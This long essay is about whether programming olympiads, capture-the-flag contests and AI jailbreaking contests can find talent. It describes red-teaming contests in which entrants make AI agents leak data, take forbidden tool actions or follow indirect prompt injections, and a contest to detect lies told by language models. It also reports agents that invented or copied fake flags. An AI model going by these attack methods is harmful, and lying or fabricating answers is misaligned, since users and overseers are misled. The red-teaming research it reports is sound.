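Programming contests have a worse reputation, largely because of one remark. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, said in a talk that the company had applied machine learning to its own hiring and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that winners were used to producing solutions fast, and that people did better in the job when they went slowly and made sure things were right. The programming blog catonmat reported the remark and added the advice "Don't hire competitive programmers".

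The study behind it was weaker than that. Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest, Code Jam, described it in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). In the mid-2000s a team built a model that gave each feature of an employee a positive or negative score. The relevant feature was taking part in contests, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had lost in an easy regional round. Many features overlapped, which makes any one score hard to interpret. Furrow also recalls, from hearsay, that senior engineers attacked the findings and the project closed soon afterwards.

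Norvig later withdrew the claim. He explained that the correlation had held in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. Anyone who tests many rare traits will find some that correlate with performance by chance, and it is easy to invent an explanation. His own explanation, about speed and care, was convincing enough that people repeated it for years.

Even a real negative correlation between contest skill and job performance among Google's employees would not have shown that contest skill was bad for the work, because hiring can produce such a correlation by itself. *Berksons paradox* (2015) gives the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and from 0 to 100 on job performance, and admits those whose total is at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among those admitted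 is −0.5. Applicants with 60 for contests need at least 90 for job performance to get in, so those admitted average 95 for job performance, while applicants with 100 for contests need only 50, and those admitted average 75.

The same thing happens when an employer, who can't see future job performance, uses an interview instead. Suppose that each contest point predicts 3 more units of later performance and each interview point predicts 5, and that the two scores are unrelated among applicants. The employer adds the scores with equal weight and hires everyone above a bar. Of two people with the same total, the one with an extra contest point has one fewer interview point, so their expected performance is 5 − 3 = 2 units lower. If few people clear the bar, most of those who do are close to it, so hires with higher contest scores will tend to perform worse, even though higher contest scores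 predict better performance among applicants.

The employer gave the contest too much weight. With weights of 3 for the contest and 5 for the interview, a contest point would have made up for only three-fifths of an interview point, and the two people would have been equally good. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) suggests that Google did the same, and Furrow agrees, citing his own case. He had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, and Google took him on as an intern after a single phone interview.

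Restriction of range, by contrast, makes a correlation smaller but does not reverse it. If contest winners do worse than their colleagues, their employer should therefore first check how much weight it gave the contest when hiring them. Some winners have done very well. Jakub Pachocki, who won Code Jam in 2012 from a field of 35,000, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024.

### Early stars and adult ones

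A similar argument began in December 2025 over a much larger body of evidence. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 data sets on 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, chess and classical music. It found that the best young performers and the best adult performers in a field are mostly different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who compete internationally as juniors never compete internationally as seniors, and 72% of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors.

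The headline figure, that the two groups are nearly 90% different, combines these percentages. If there are 100 junior internationals, 18 go on to compete as seniors. Those 18 make up 28% of the seniors, so there are about 64 seniors. The two groups together contain about 146 people (100 + 64 − 18), and the 18 who competed at both levels are about 12% of them. The overlap between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten is about as small.

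The same review also reports that the odds of reaching senior international level were 49 times as high for junior internationals as for everyone else in their sport. Both findings can be true because junior internationals are fewer than 1% of young athletes. An organisation that contacted only former champions would therefore reach excellent prospects but miss most of the people it wanted.

Güllich and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse when young. At age 14, chess players who later ranked in the world's top three were rated an average of 62 points below those who later ranked fourth to tenth. Nobel laureates had started more slowly than nominees who never won. World-class adults had also spent more time on other sports or disciplines. The chess comparison involves only 24 players, but the pattern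 is similar across fields.

Critics replied that selection could explain the negative relationship. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations, and data from chess and athletics, in which selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's relationship with performance. The review had rejected two statistical explanations, restriction of range and regression to the mean, because neither fits a negative relationship. That reasoning doesn't cover the kind of selection in the Google example, which can produce a negative relationship. However, if both kinds of performance follow bell curves and only adult performance decides who counts as elite, a positive correlation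 shrinks but stays positive. Selection can reverse it only if something else is also happening, such as early success helping people into the elite by another route.

The finding that most adult stars were not young stars doesn't depend on this dispute, since it comes from counting people. It applies strongly to using a school medal to judge what someone can do at 30, but less to a contest for adults that leads to a job within months, because the entrants have less time to change.

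### Writing to the medallists

Olympiads publish their results, so an organisation can look for people whom others have already ranked. *Pavel Durov Puts $116K Into IOAI 2026* (Blake, 2026) reports that a newer contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, drew 466 school students from 108 countries to Astana in August 2026 and gave medals to 220 of them. Its problems are in machine learning, so its medallists are an obvious group for AI safety organisations to contact.

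The best-documented attempt to reach olympiad winners began with a crowdfunding campaign in Russia, which paid to print about 21,000 copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction novel whose hero tries to understand magic scientifically. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the first people to write about the danger of advanced AI. In December 2022 the organisers began sending copies to olympiad winners who asked for one, often with *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*, two non-fiction books that discuss risks from AI.

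One organiser later wrote that the group had contact details for 1,500 students and former students who had won international or Russian olympiads, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its informatics counterpart. Nobody had time to do more with the list than email some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. A couple of them became fellows. The organiser wanted Russian-speaking AI safety researchers to go through the medallists by hand, send the promising ones a short summary of the risk from AI and offer them a call. The organiser thought this would be a better use of time than most technical alignment research for most of the people able to do it.

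A critic replied that the project had taken a $28,000 grant, given away a story that anyone could read online for free, and never followed up. The critic had confused two projects, because the grant had gone to other people. The Russian group had paid for its books with the crowdfunded money and then about 2.2 million roubles of its own. But the complaint about follow-up was fair, as the organiser had admitted in the appeal. Delivery cost about $5 a copy, or around $7,500 for 1,500 people, not including printing. Nobody talked to the recipients afterwards, which would have taken far more of the researchers' time than delivery did.

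Medallists disagreed about the plan. One IMO medallist doubted that science olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience, and saw no value in giving the book to potential alignment researchers. Another, who had come to AI safety partly through reading it ten years earlier, called the plan extremely reasonable. The organiser said that nearly everyone of Russian origin now working in AI safety had got there because of the book, and that a gold medallist in informatics had recently been in touch while working through ARENA, a training course in technical skills for AI safety research.

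If the organiser is right, the book mattered a great deal to the people who joined. But that doesn't show what share of readers join, which a plan to contact 1,500 more depends on. An easy way to estimate the effect of following up was to write to a random half of the list and, a year later, compare how many people in each half had applied to an AI safety programme.

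## Capture-the-flag contests and the effect of AI agents

Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) set tasks that are closer to real work than olympiad problems are, and security employers can look for candidates in their public rankings. But most CTFs are held online without supervision, so AI agents have undermined CTF scores as evidence of contestants' ability more than they have undermined scores from supervised olympiads.

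### From challenge to scoreboard

Most CTFs use the jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. The organiser puts up a board of challenges sorted by subject, such as cryptography, web security, forensics (recovering evidence from files) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A team picks a challenge, downloads its files or connects to its server, and looks for the flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals the flag, whose format the rules usually give in advance. The team pastes the flag into the contest website, which checks it and awards points. If two teams tie, the faster one usually ranks higher.

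Nobody has to read the solutions, so a correct flag shows only that the team obtained it somehow.

Some organisers fix the points in advance. Others let the value of a challenge fall as more teams solve it. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, part of the manual for a program that runs CTFs, gives a common rule, and EC-Council's *Challenge Scoring System* uses the same one:

value = initial + (minimum − initial) × (solves/decay)²

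Here "decay" is the number of solves that brings the challenge down to its minimum value. A challenge that starts at 500 points, with a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, is worth this much after 25 solves:

500 + (100 − 500) × (25/50)² = 500 − 100 = 400.

A challenge whose value falls as more teams solve it might be worth 496 points after five solves and 100 after fifty. The new value applies to every team that has solved the challenge, so the first solvers lose points too. The organiser doesn't have to guess how hard each challenge is, but a team's score depends on who else enters. If five teams solve this challenge without AI agents and 45 more then solve it with them, each of the first five loses 396 points.

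In the attack-defence format, every team runs a copy of the same flawed software, which it must repair and keep working while attacking the other teams' copies. The best-known example is the final at DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* lists separate scores for attack, defence and "king of the hill", in which teams compete for control of a shared target. The winners scored 400 for attack and 377 for defence. The runners-up scored 314 and 400, and lost by 26 points overall. An employer who wanted people to protect systems might have preferred the runners-up, but could not have seen their stronger defence from the total scores alone.

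CTFs usually rank teams, which is awkward for an organiser looking for individuals. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a Brazilian team of roughly 73 people that came 28th out of 686 in the DEF CON qualifier, but an organiser could learn almost nothing about any one member from that result. Individual scores can be much more informative. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) calculated individual scores at a university CTF and found a player who had attended only one CTF before but earned 60% of a three-person team's points. A talent-search contest should record who submitted each flag and ask teams who did the work.

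### Recruiting from the rankings

Organizers run some contests to find recruits. The first winner of the government-backed Cyber Security Challenge UK, in 2011, was Dan Summers, a postman whom a search through CVs would probably have missed. He went on to join Royal Mail's information security team.

Strong players and professionals also overlap. UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025) reports that the team that won the DEF CON final every year from 2022 to 2025 combined student clubs from two universities with a team from Theori, a company started by Carnegie Mellon alumni. But cases like these can't show how well contest scores predict job performance, because they leave out high scorers who did badly at work and good professionals who never played.

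A CTF resembles a work sample for security jobs but leaves out much of the work. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares CTFs with penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to look for flaws in its systems. A CTF challenge is small and has a planned solution, and players know at once when they have found it. A penetration tester searches a huge system for an unknown number of flaws, has to decide which apparent flaws are real, and explains to the client why they matter. Testing systems outside the agreed targets can be disastrous, whereas a CTF player who breaks the rules risks little more than disqualification. Alignment research is even less like a CTF, since researchers often have to choose the problem themselves and have no flag to confirm that they have solved it.

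### Contests that put a model in place of the server

Interpretability researchers have adopted the CTF format. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, trained two small neural networks on labels that followed secret rules, and challenged other researchers to work out the rules by studying the networks. One network classified images of handwritten digits and the other classified pairs of numbers. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges within a few months.

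The secret rule works much like a flag, but an entrant might guess it from the network's outputs without understanding how the network works internally. An organiser who wants to find interpretability researchers should also ask entrants to explain how the network computes the answer. Casper wanted to test interpretability methods, not to recruit, and Hobbhahn was not an undiscovered talent, since he was about to launch Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

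Cadenza Labs ran a larger contest, *Aletheia's Quest*, with Northeastern University and Schmidt Sciences from 29 June to 26 July 2026. Nine independent groups prepared datasets of statements by language models that had been induced to lie in various ways, and contestants built detectors to pick out the lies. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. The organisers judged belief by whether the model consistently showed that it knew the truth, including when it was under no pressure to lie. Teams could study the models' outputs and internal workings.

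The organisers ranked detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They averaged each detector's AUROC over several sets of statements that the teams had not seen. A detector that scored 0.95 on one set and 0.55 on another would average 0.75 and lose to one that scored 0.80 on both. This rewards methods that work on unfamiliar kinds of lie, as a real lie detector would need to. A continuous score is also less likely than a fixed list of flags to leave the top teams tied.

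Aletheia's Quest offered $50,000 in prizes and invitations to an event in Boston, but advertised no jobs. It would still have given a recruiter useful evidence, because each team submitted its code with a written explanation of its method, and judges could reward ideas as well as scores. However, the organisers screened applications by team and technical approach, so an outsider needed a promising application to enter.

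### AI agents climb the rankings

In March 2025 AI agents could already beat most CTF players, but not the best. Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice and runs contests, worked with the research group Palisade Research to enter eight teams of AI agents in a contest against human teams. Five of the eight solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). Nineteen human teams solved all 20, and the best AI team came 20th out of 403 teams. Only about 150 human teams took an active part, so the best AI team finished in roughly the top eighth of active teams.

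One of the agents was Claude, which Anthropic entered in seven contests that year. The employee responsible was moving house, started Claude 32 minutes late, and left it to solve challenges on its own. Claude came 297th out of 10,460 teams in picoCTF, a contest mainly for students. In a contest for technology companies, it solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour but only two more in the next two days. It solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests.

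By November the agents' advantage over ordinary players was large. Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams of AI agents overseen by people. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Teams were not assigned to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from who chose to use AI. Even so, the pattern suggests that AI helps weaker teams catch up with stronger ones, which would make it harder to tell them apart by their results.

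The change was clear at BSidesSF, a CTF of easy to medium difficulty in San Francisco. Sixteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, whereas only the winners had come close in 2025, and the top ten had fully automated the work. A player from Include Security, who came fifth in 2025 competing alone, estimated that the same unaided performance would have placed about 75th in 2026. The player's agent, running on a $100-a-month subscription, solved almost every challenge but was too slow for the top ten. Tied teams were ranked by speed, and the faster teams ran more agents.

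### Six years of picoCTF

The best record of the change comes from Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF contest. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the contest's results from 2021 to 2026.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between ranks 1 and 50 | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
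| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 2022 gap is not directly comparable with the others because that year had more challenges. The contest lasted 14 days until 2024 and has lasted ten days since, so teams in 2026 did better despite having less time than most earlier teams.

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every challenge. This is a ceiling effect, in which many top entrants reach the maximum score and the scores no longer distinguish between them. An organiser who wanted to interview 20 teams would have had to choose from these 50 at random or by finishing time. One team finished in less than eight hours, which may reflect its software more than its members' ability.

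Weaker players improved as well. Across the field, the share of hard challenges solved rose from 5–7% to above 18%. Half of American school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about a fifth the year before. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes to five. A few teams with good agents could have caused that drop, since it depends only on the fastest team for each challenge, but they could not have caused the improvement across the field.

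Among people who returned for a second contest, 84% of those who came back before AI tools were widely available improved their percentile (the share of the field they beat), compared with 41% of those who came back after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later group relied on AI instead of learning, though they say the data can't confirm this.

The comparison is weak evidence for that. A percentile measures people against each other, so someone can learn a lot and still fall behind if newcomers arrive with better tools. The earlier group of 800 people also covers only the change from 2021 to 2022, when picoCTF expanded its track for beginners. If that brought in more novices, returning players would have risen in the rankings without improving much. The later group has 3,824 people and probably includes a wider range of players.

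Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools anyone used, so they attribute the break in 2026 to AI by ruling out other explanations. They say the challenges were as hard as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions began as soon as the contest opened. They also argue that an influx of talented people would have raised everyone's performance, whereas returning players improved less than before. This last argument fails because strong newcomers would push returning players down the percentiles. Still, an influx of talent could hardly explain why hard challenges that used to take hours were solved in minutes, or why the same thing happened at BSidesSF in the same season. AI is by far the most likely main cause, although the data don't show how much it contributed to any one team's score.

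Some contestants did not supervise their agents. A number of them wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking them. Some also asked the organisers to get the websites taken down.

### What a score measures when everyone has an assistant

Tang and colleagues studied how people used AI during a 24-hour university CTF. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that recorded their conversations with it. The 17 challenges were new, so neither people nor models could have seen the answers before.

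Most participants had said they would work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, the typical player came back with the result 23 seconds later, and almost nobody rejected a suggestion after reading it. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought players were often just passing messages between the AI and the computer.

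Knowing how to use AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Among people with little CTF expertise but a lot of experience with AI, 64% earned middling or high scores. Among people with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. The highest scorers had both kinds of expertise. Participants rated their own expertise and the groups were small, but the result suggests that a CTF that allows AI still measures something about the person. Employers who expect staff to work with AI may even prefer this kind of contest.

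Agents working alone did better than most of the people. Tang and colleagues tested four agents on the same challenges. The best earned 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost less than $100 in model fees. With a few hints from a person, it solved two more challenges and would have won. The same agent earned only 1,100 points when it ran on a weaker model. If contestants bring their own tools, the model they pay for can make a difference that large. The study used models from 2025, so its results probably understate what agents can do now.

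Unequal help reduces a contest's validity even when nobody reaches the maximum score. Suppose a contest would have a validity of 0.5 if everyone worked alone, and each score is now the sum of what the person and the agent contribute. If the agents' contributions have the same variance as the people's and are unrelated to ability, the validity becomes

0.5 × √(1/(1 + 1)) = 0.35.

In the earlier example of 1,000 entrants, 50 of them capable, the top 20 would then include about four capable people instead of six. If the agents' contributions had three times the variance, the validity would be 0.25 and the top 20 would include about three capable people. The loss is smaller if capable people also get more out of their agents, as the university contest suggests they do.

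### Whether rank still means anything

*The CTF scene is dead* (May 2026), by a player who won Australia's largest CTF and later joined a leading international team, argues that open online contests have become "pay-to-win" and a poor basis for recruiting, because rankings now reward people for running many agents on the best models. Teams that refuse to use AI fall behind whatever their skill. A high rank doesn't show much skill with AI either, because anyone can download most of the software needed to run the agents; the winners at BSidesSF, for example, published theirs.

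According to the essay, beginners also used to see themselves climb the rankings as they learned, but now they have a reason to hand the work to an agent before they have learned to do it. If so, there will eventually be fewer skilled people for contests to find, and they will be harder to identify.

Later results are mixed. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came only 18th in the general division of the July 2026 final of Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul. But the human finalists had AI too, and the article reports that skill in combining several models decided who won. At Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 15 teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* finds accounts set up for AI agents in 17 of the top 25 teams, but in only 16 of the next 75. Those accounts earned 4.6% of all points,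 though this does not include any answers that people copied from an agent.

Hack The Box concludes that AI amplifies expertise instead of replacing it. The company sells training for both people and agents, so this conclusion suits its business. It also accepts that it can't tell from its figures whether agents caused the high rankings. Strong teams may have been the first to adopt agents.

The hardest contests can still separate teams. Georgia Tech reported that the winners of the DEF CON final in August 2026 had 578,103 points and the runners-up 454,797. But only twelve of more than 2,000 teams reached the final in 2025, through an online qualifier. The 2026 qualifier allowed AI help as long as people led the work. *The CTF scene is dead* points out that agents can fill the places in a final if they can get through the qualifier.

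Harder challenges may not stay unsolved for long either. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult cyber range that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks.

### Bans, separate divisions and supervised rounds

Chess remains a contest between people, although computers have long beaten the best players. Its organisers ban computers during games and can watch the players. RITSEC, a university CTF, tried a strict ban on AI in its online contest in 2026. *ritsec 2026* (2026), by one of the organisers, reports that they disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams. They had checked only the teams near the top, and the writer is confident that checking further down would have caught many more. Of the world's 50 highest-ranked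 CTF teams, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of them.

The most obvious sign of cheating was a made-up flag. A model that can't solve a challenge will often invent a plausible answer, and a careless contestant will submit it. The organisers also looked for solutions that came too fast, and asked teams they suspected to explain their work. People who had solved a challenge themselves were usually keen to talk about it, while many of the others sent polished text that a model had clearly written. About twenty teams appealed, and one succeeded. The organiser doubts these methods will keep working for long. Some teams also had honest members who did not know their teammates were cheating.

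For a talent search, asking entrants to explain their solutions may be more useful than banning AI agents. Organisers have to talk to the top entrants before hiring them anyway, and could ask each one to explain a solution live and then adapt it to a new condition. This takes far less time than enforcing a ban on every entrant, but it doesn't help capable people whom agents have pushed too far down the ranking to be interviewed.

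Another CTF, KalmarCTF, let teams declare that they had used little AI and appear on a separate scoreboard. Teams had little reason to lie because the scoreboard had no prizes, but that would change if an employer began recruiting from it. NeuroGrid's separate divisions for people and AI also rely on honesty, because the organiser of an online contest can't easily tell whether a team in the human division is using an agent.

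In-person supervision addresses the problem more directly, and Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparison to move to classrooms, clubs and local events, where people can see how others work. It costs more and excludes people who can't travel. As a compromise, the organiser could keep the online round open to everyone and invite perhaps the top 100 to a supervised round, at local sites where possible. The online round would then only need to filter roughly, but if too many entrants reached the maximum score, the organiser would have no basis for choosing the 100.

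Other organisers have made working with agents part of the task. The iCTF (2026), a contest for students, introduced "agentic" challenges built around AI agents, which made up 16 of the 39 challenges in its school division. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked entrants to build agents that respond to break-ins. According to the institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 90 professionals ran 1,775 tests on 123 entries and attacked the agents' safeguards as part of the judging. The SANS format gives much richer evidence than a flag and is closer to what safety engineers do, but it gives up automatic marking, the CTF's main advantage for an organiser with few staff.

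## Jailbreaking contests

A jailbreaking contest is like a CTF in which contestants attack an AI model instead of a vulnerable server. The simplest kind requires little preparation, since a contestant types a message to a chatbot and sees within moments whether the attempt has worked. The organiser may not know whether a solution exists, unlike in a CTF, where the organiser plants each flaw and knows how to reach it. Croft, a contestant in Gray Swan's first championship in September 2024, writes in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that three of the 25 models were still unbroken after the original 24 hours, and the company extended the contest to a month.

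### How a contest runs

The organiser gathers models from several developers and hides the models' names, so contestants can't go straight for one with a reputation for weakness. The organiser also publishes a list of forbidden behaviours, which are specific things the models should refuse to do, such as showing a user another patient's medical records. Getting one model to perform one forbidden behaviour is called a break.

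In spring 2025 Gray Swan ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The targets were AI agents with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' paper, describes 22 models and 44 behaviours, which contestants received in four weekly waves. Contestants tried to make the agents leak confidential information, produce prohibited content, take forbidden actions with their tools, or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions.

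Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. AI systems judged the attempts first, and contestants could appeal to human experts. At a minute per attempt, people would have needed 30,000 hours to judge them all. Appeals mostly correct cases where the AI judge wrongly rejected a break, because contestants have no reason to appeal when they get credit for a false one. Some of the skill in such a contest may therefore be skill at satisfying the judge.

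Prizes reward the number of breaks, speed and being first. In 2024 a model counted as broken once someone got it to comply with three harmful requests. The first person to break a model earned $1,000 if it was among the first 20 broken and $2,000 if it was among the last five. The ten contestants who broke the most models also got $1,000 each, with ties decided by time, for a total of $40,000 in prizes. In 2025 Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 people, an average of just under $1,100 each (Gray Swan, 2025). Some went to first-timers who achieved a break, and some to people who found models refusing harmless requests. According to contest theory, spreading the money this way gives middling contestants a reason to keep trying.

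### From the leaderboard to a job

The 2024 championship drew 631 participants and 100,000 attempts, according to Gray Swan (2024), and the top ten could be considered for an interview at the company. In 2025 the top ten won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The top ten made up 1.6% of participants in 2024 and about 0.5% in 2025.

Gray Swan also ran smaller contests, with prize pools as low as $1,000. In June 2025 it added weekly challenges, which it advertised as a route into red-teaming careers (Gray Swan, 2025). The results build up on each contestant's profile. For a recruiter, a year of weekly results should be more reliable than one month's ranking, but it also favours people with free time every week.

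The most exact count of hires is from mid-2025, when four full-time staff, nine contractors and one intern at Gray Swan had started as contestants, according to Croft in *AI Red Teaming*. Gray Swan has also reported that it had connected "dozens of participants to contracts and jobs". Neither count includes names or the number of people who came through the promised interviews, and the exact one covers only Gray Swan's own hires. It is therefore unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute hired any of the ten.

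Fourteen people are less than 1% of those who entered. That share is a poor measure of how many others could have done the work, since a company with about 50 staff in 2026 can hire only a limited number. Croft's case suggests that Gray Swan also considers people who finish below the top ten. Croft came 31st in the 2024 championship, with 1,900 points against a top score of 2,300, after repeatedly losing power and internet access in Puerto Rico. By mid-2025 Croft was writing on Gray Swan's website about what "we" at the company do. If Croft was one of the hires, a cut-off at tenth place would have excluded someone the company wanted.

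In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The headline in Gray Swan's *Latest News* gives the aim as finding "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Kahn reports that the new platform has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, certificates to show employers, and a route into paid testing for top performers.

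In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers AI developers private red teaming by hand-picked top performers from its contests. Because this work is paid, the company has a reason to choose well. It can see both how these people scored and how they did for clients, so it could estimate how well contest scores predict performance on client work. That would be much better evidence than a count of hires, although it would still be hard to interpret because only top scorers are chosen (restriction of range).

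### Five contestants with the same score

The 2025 leaderboard ranked people by unique breaks and then by speed.

| Rank | Unique breaks | Total prize money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 924 | $7,332 |
| 2 | 924 | $5,914 |
| 3 | 924 | $6,740 |
| 4 | 924 | $9,262 |
| 5 | 924 | $3,659 |
| 6 | 910 | $6,436 |
| 10 | 835 | $5,205 |

The top score is 44 × 21, so it was apparently the maximum, with every behaviour broken on 21 of the 22 models. (Two models joined near the end, which may be why one didn't count.) The top five tied on number of breaks, a ceiling effect that also appeared in hacking contests. Their order depended on who finished sooner, which can reflect skill but also who was free when each week's behaviours came out. The contestant in fourth place won the most money, because the side prizes for things like first breaks were worth more than the prizes for final rank.

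Even below the maximum, a break count partly reflects how often a contestant could reuse the same attack. A US government centre, CAISI, helped to analyse a later Gray Swan contest with 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack often worked across models and scenarios, and that attacks on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. One good idea can therefore produce many breaks. A contestant with a single idea that works on all 21 models scores higher than one with 15 separate ideas that each work on one model.

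So 924 combinations of model and behaviour are much less informative about a contestant than 924 independent problems would be. In the earlier example, each problem had a validity of 0.25 and any two correlated at 0.2. With those figures, 44 problems would give a combined validity of 0.54, and 924 would give 0.56. A developer learns a lot about the models when every behaviour is repeated on 21 of them, but a recruiter learns hardly anything more about the contestant.

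The count also gave equal credit for breaks of very unequal difficulty. Contestants needed an average of 68 conversations per break of the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 15 per break of the least robust, Llama 3.3. A recruiter could give harder breaks more weight, as many CTFs do, but five people who had broken everything would still tie. The number of attempts each of them needed might separate them. Recruiters would be safer checking that number after the contest than announcing it as a scoring rule, since contestants who lose points for failed attempts have less reason to experiment.

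### Harder targets and a smaller pool

The lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original platform came from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the lawyer just happened to be good at tricking models. The 2024 tasks suited such people because almost all the work was in wording the prompts.

The 2026 contest used indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches an agent through material it reads during a task. Fredrikson says attacking agents takes much more technical expertise, because contestants have to configure test environments and set up attacks inside them. He thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to do this. The platform's chat community still has about 15,000 members, but he says it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them engaged.

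Participation figures fit his account. The 2025 contest drew almost 2,000 people, and the later one with 13 models drew 464, according to Gray Swan's March 2026 summary. The drop could have other causes, since the two contests may have differed in prizes and publicity. The 2025 contest also included attacks typed directly into a chat, which are easier for a beginner to try.

This change has probably made the contests more useful as work samples but less effective at reaching outsiders. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiles a contestant who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. He was already a security engineer at a games company, so an employer could have found him from his CV. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. If so, the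 beginners' challenges may do more than the $300,000 to bring in new people.

Models have also become harder to break. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether four leading models could be jailbroken into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak FAR.AI tried, and that the cost of reliably breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between the four. A contest that used only the strongest models could leave most entrants on zero, and a recruiter can't rank tied entrants, whether they all have zero or 924. Including some weaker models avoids this.

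Software can do some of the attacking too. Gray Swan sells an automated testing tool, and it reported in December 2025 that purpose-built agents had outperformed most human professionals in a study of penetration testing. The 2026 contest rules require a person to steer each agent under test, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban. These rules keep the targets under control, but a recruiter would still have to ask whether a person or software wrote the attacks.

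### Open qualifiers and written reports

The US standards agency, NIST, tried a more public format in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter an online qualifier, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). Entrants had to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors or absurd plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The qualifier was part of a wider pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

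Getting a model to reveal spoilers is a sensible task for a talent search, because entrants need no dangerous knowledge to ask for them and judges can easily tell whether the model has revealed any. In Gray Swan's 2024 championship, by contrast, contestants had to seek instructions for making drugs and explosives, which Croft found far from their usual subjects.

The in-person round, held at a security conference that October, drew its participants from the 30 highest scorers in the qualifier. They attacked office software in two teams and assessed how useful NIST's own list of AI risks was as a guide to testing. Organisers could watch people work and see whether they could criticise a method as well as use one. Participants in a similar challenge in Singapore looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages, so that contest could reward knowledge that one in English would not reveal.

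Neither was a recruiting exercise, and the American participants got less public credit than they might have. About 40 researchers took part in the in-person round and found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results were never published, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Outsiders who enter a contest so they can show employers their work need the organiser to publish that work, or at least to confirm what they did.

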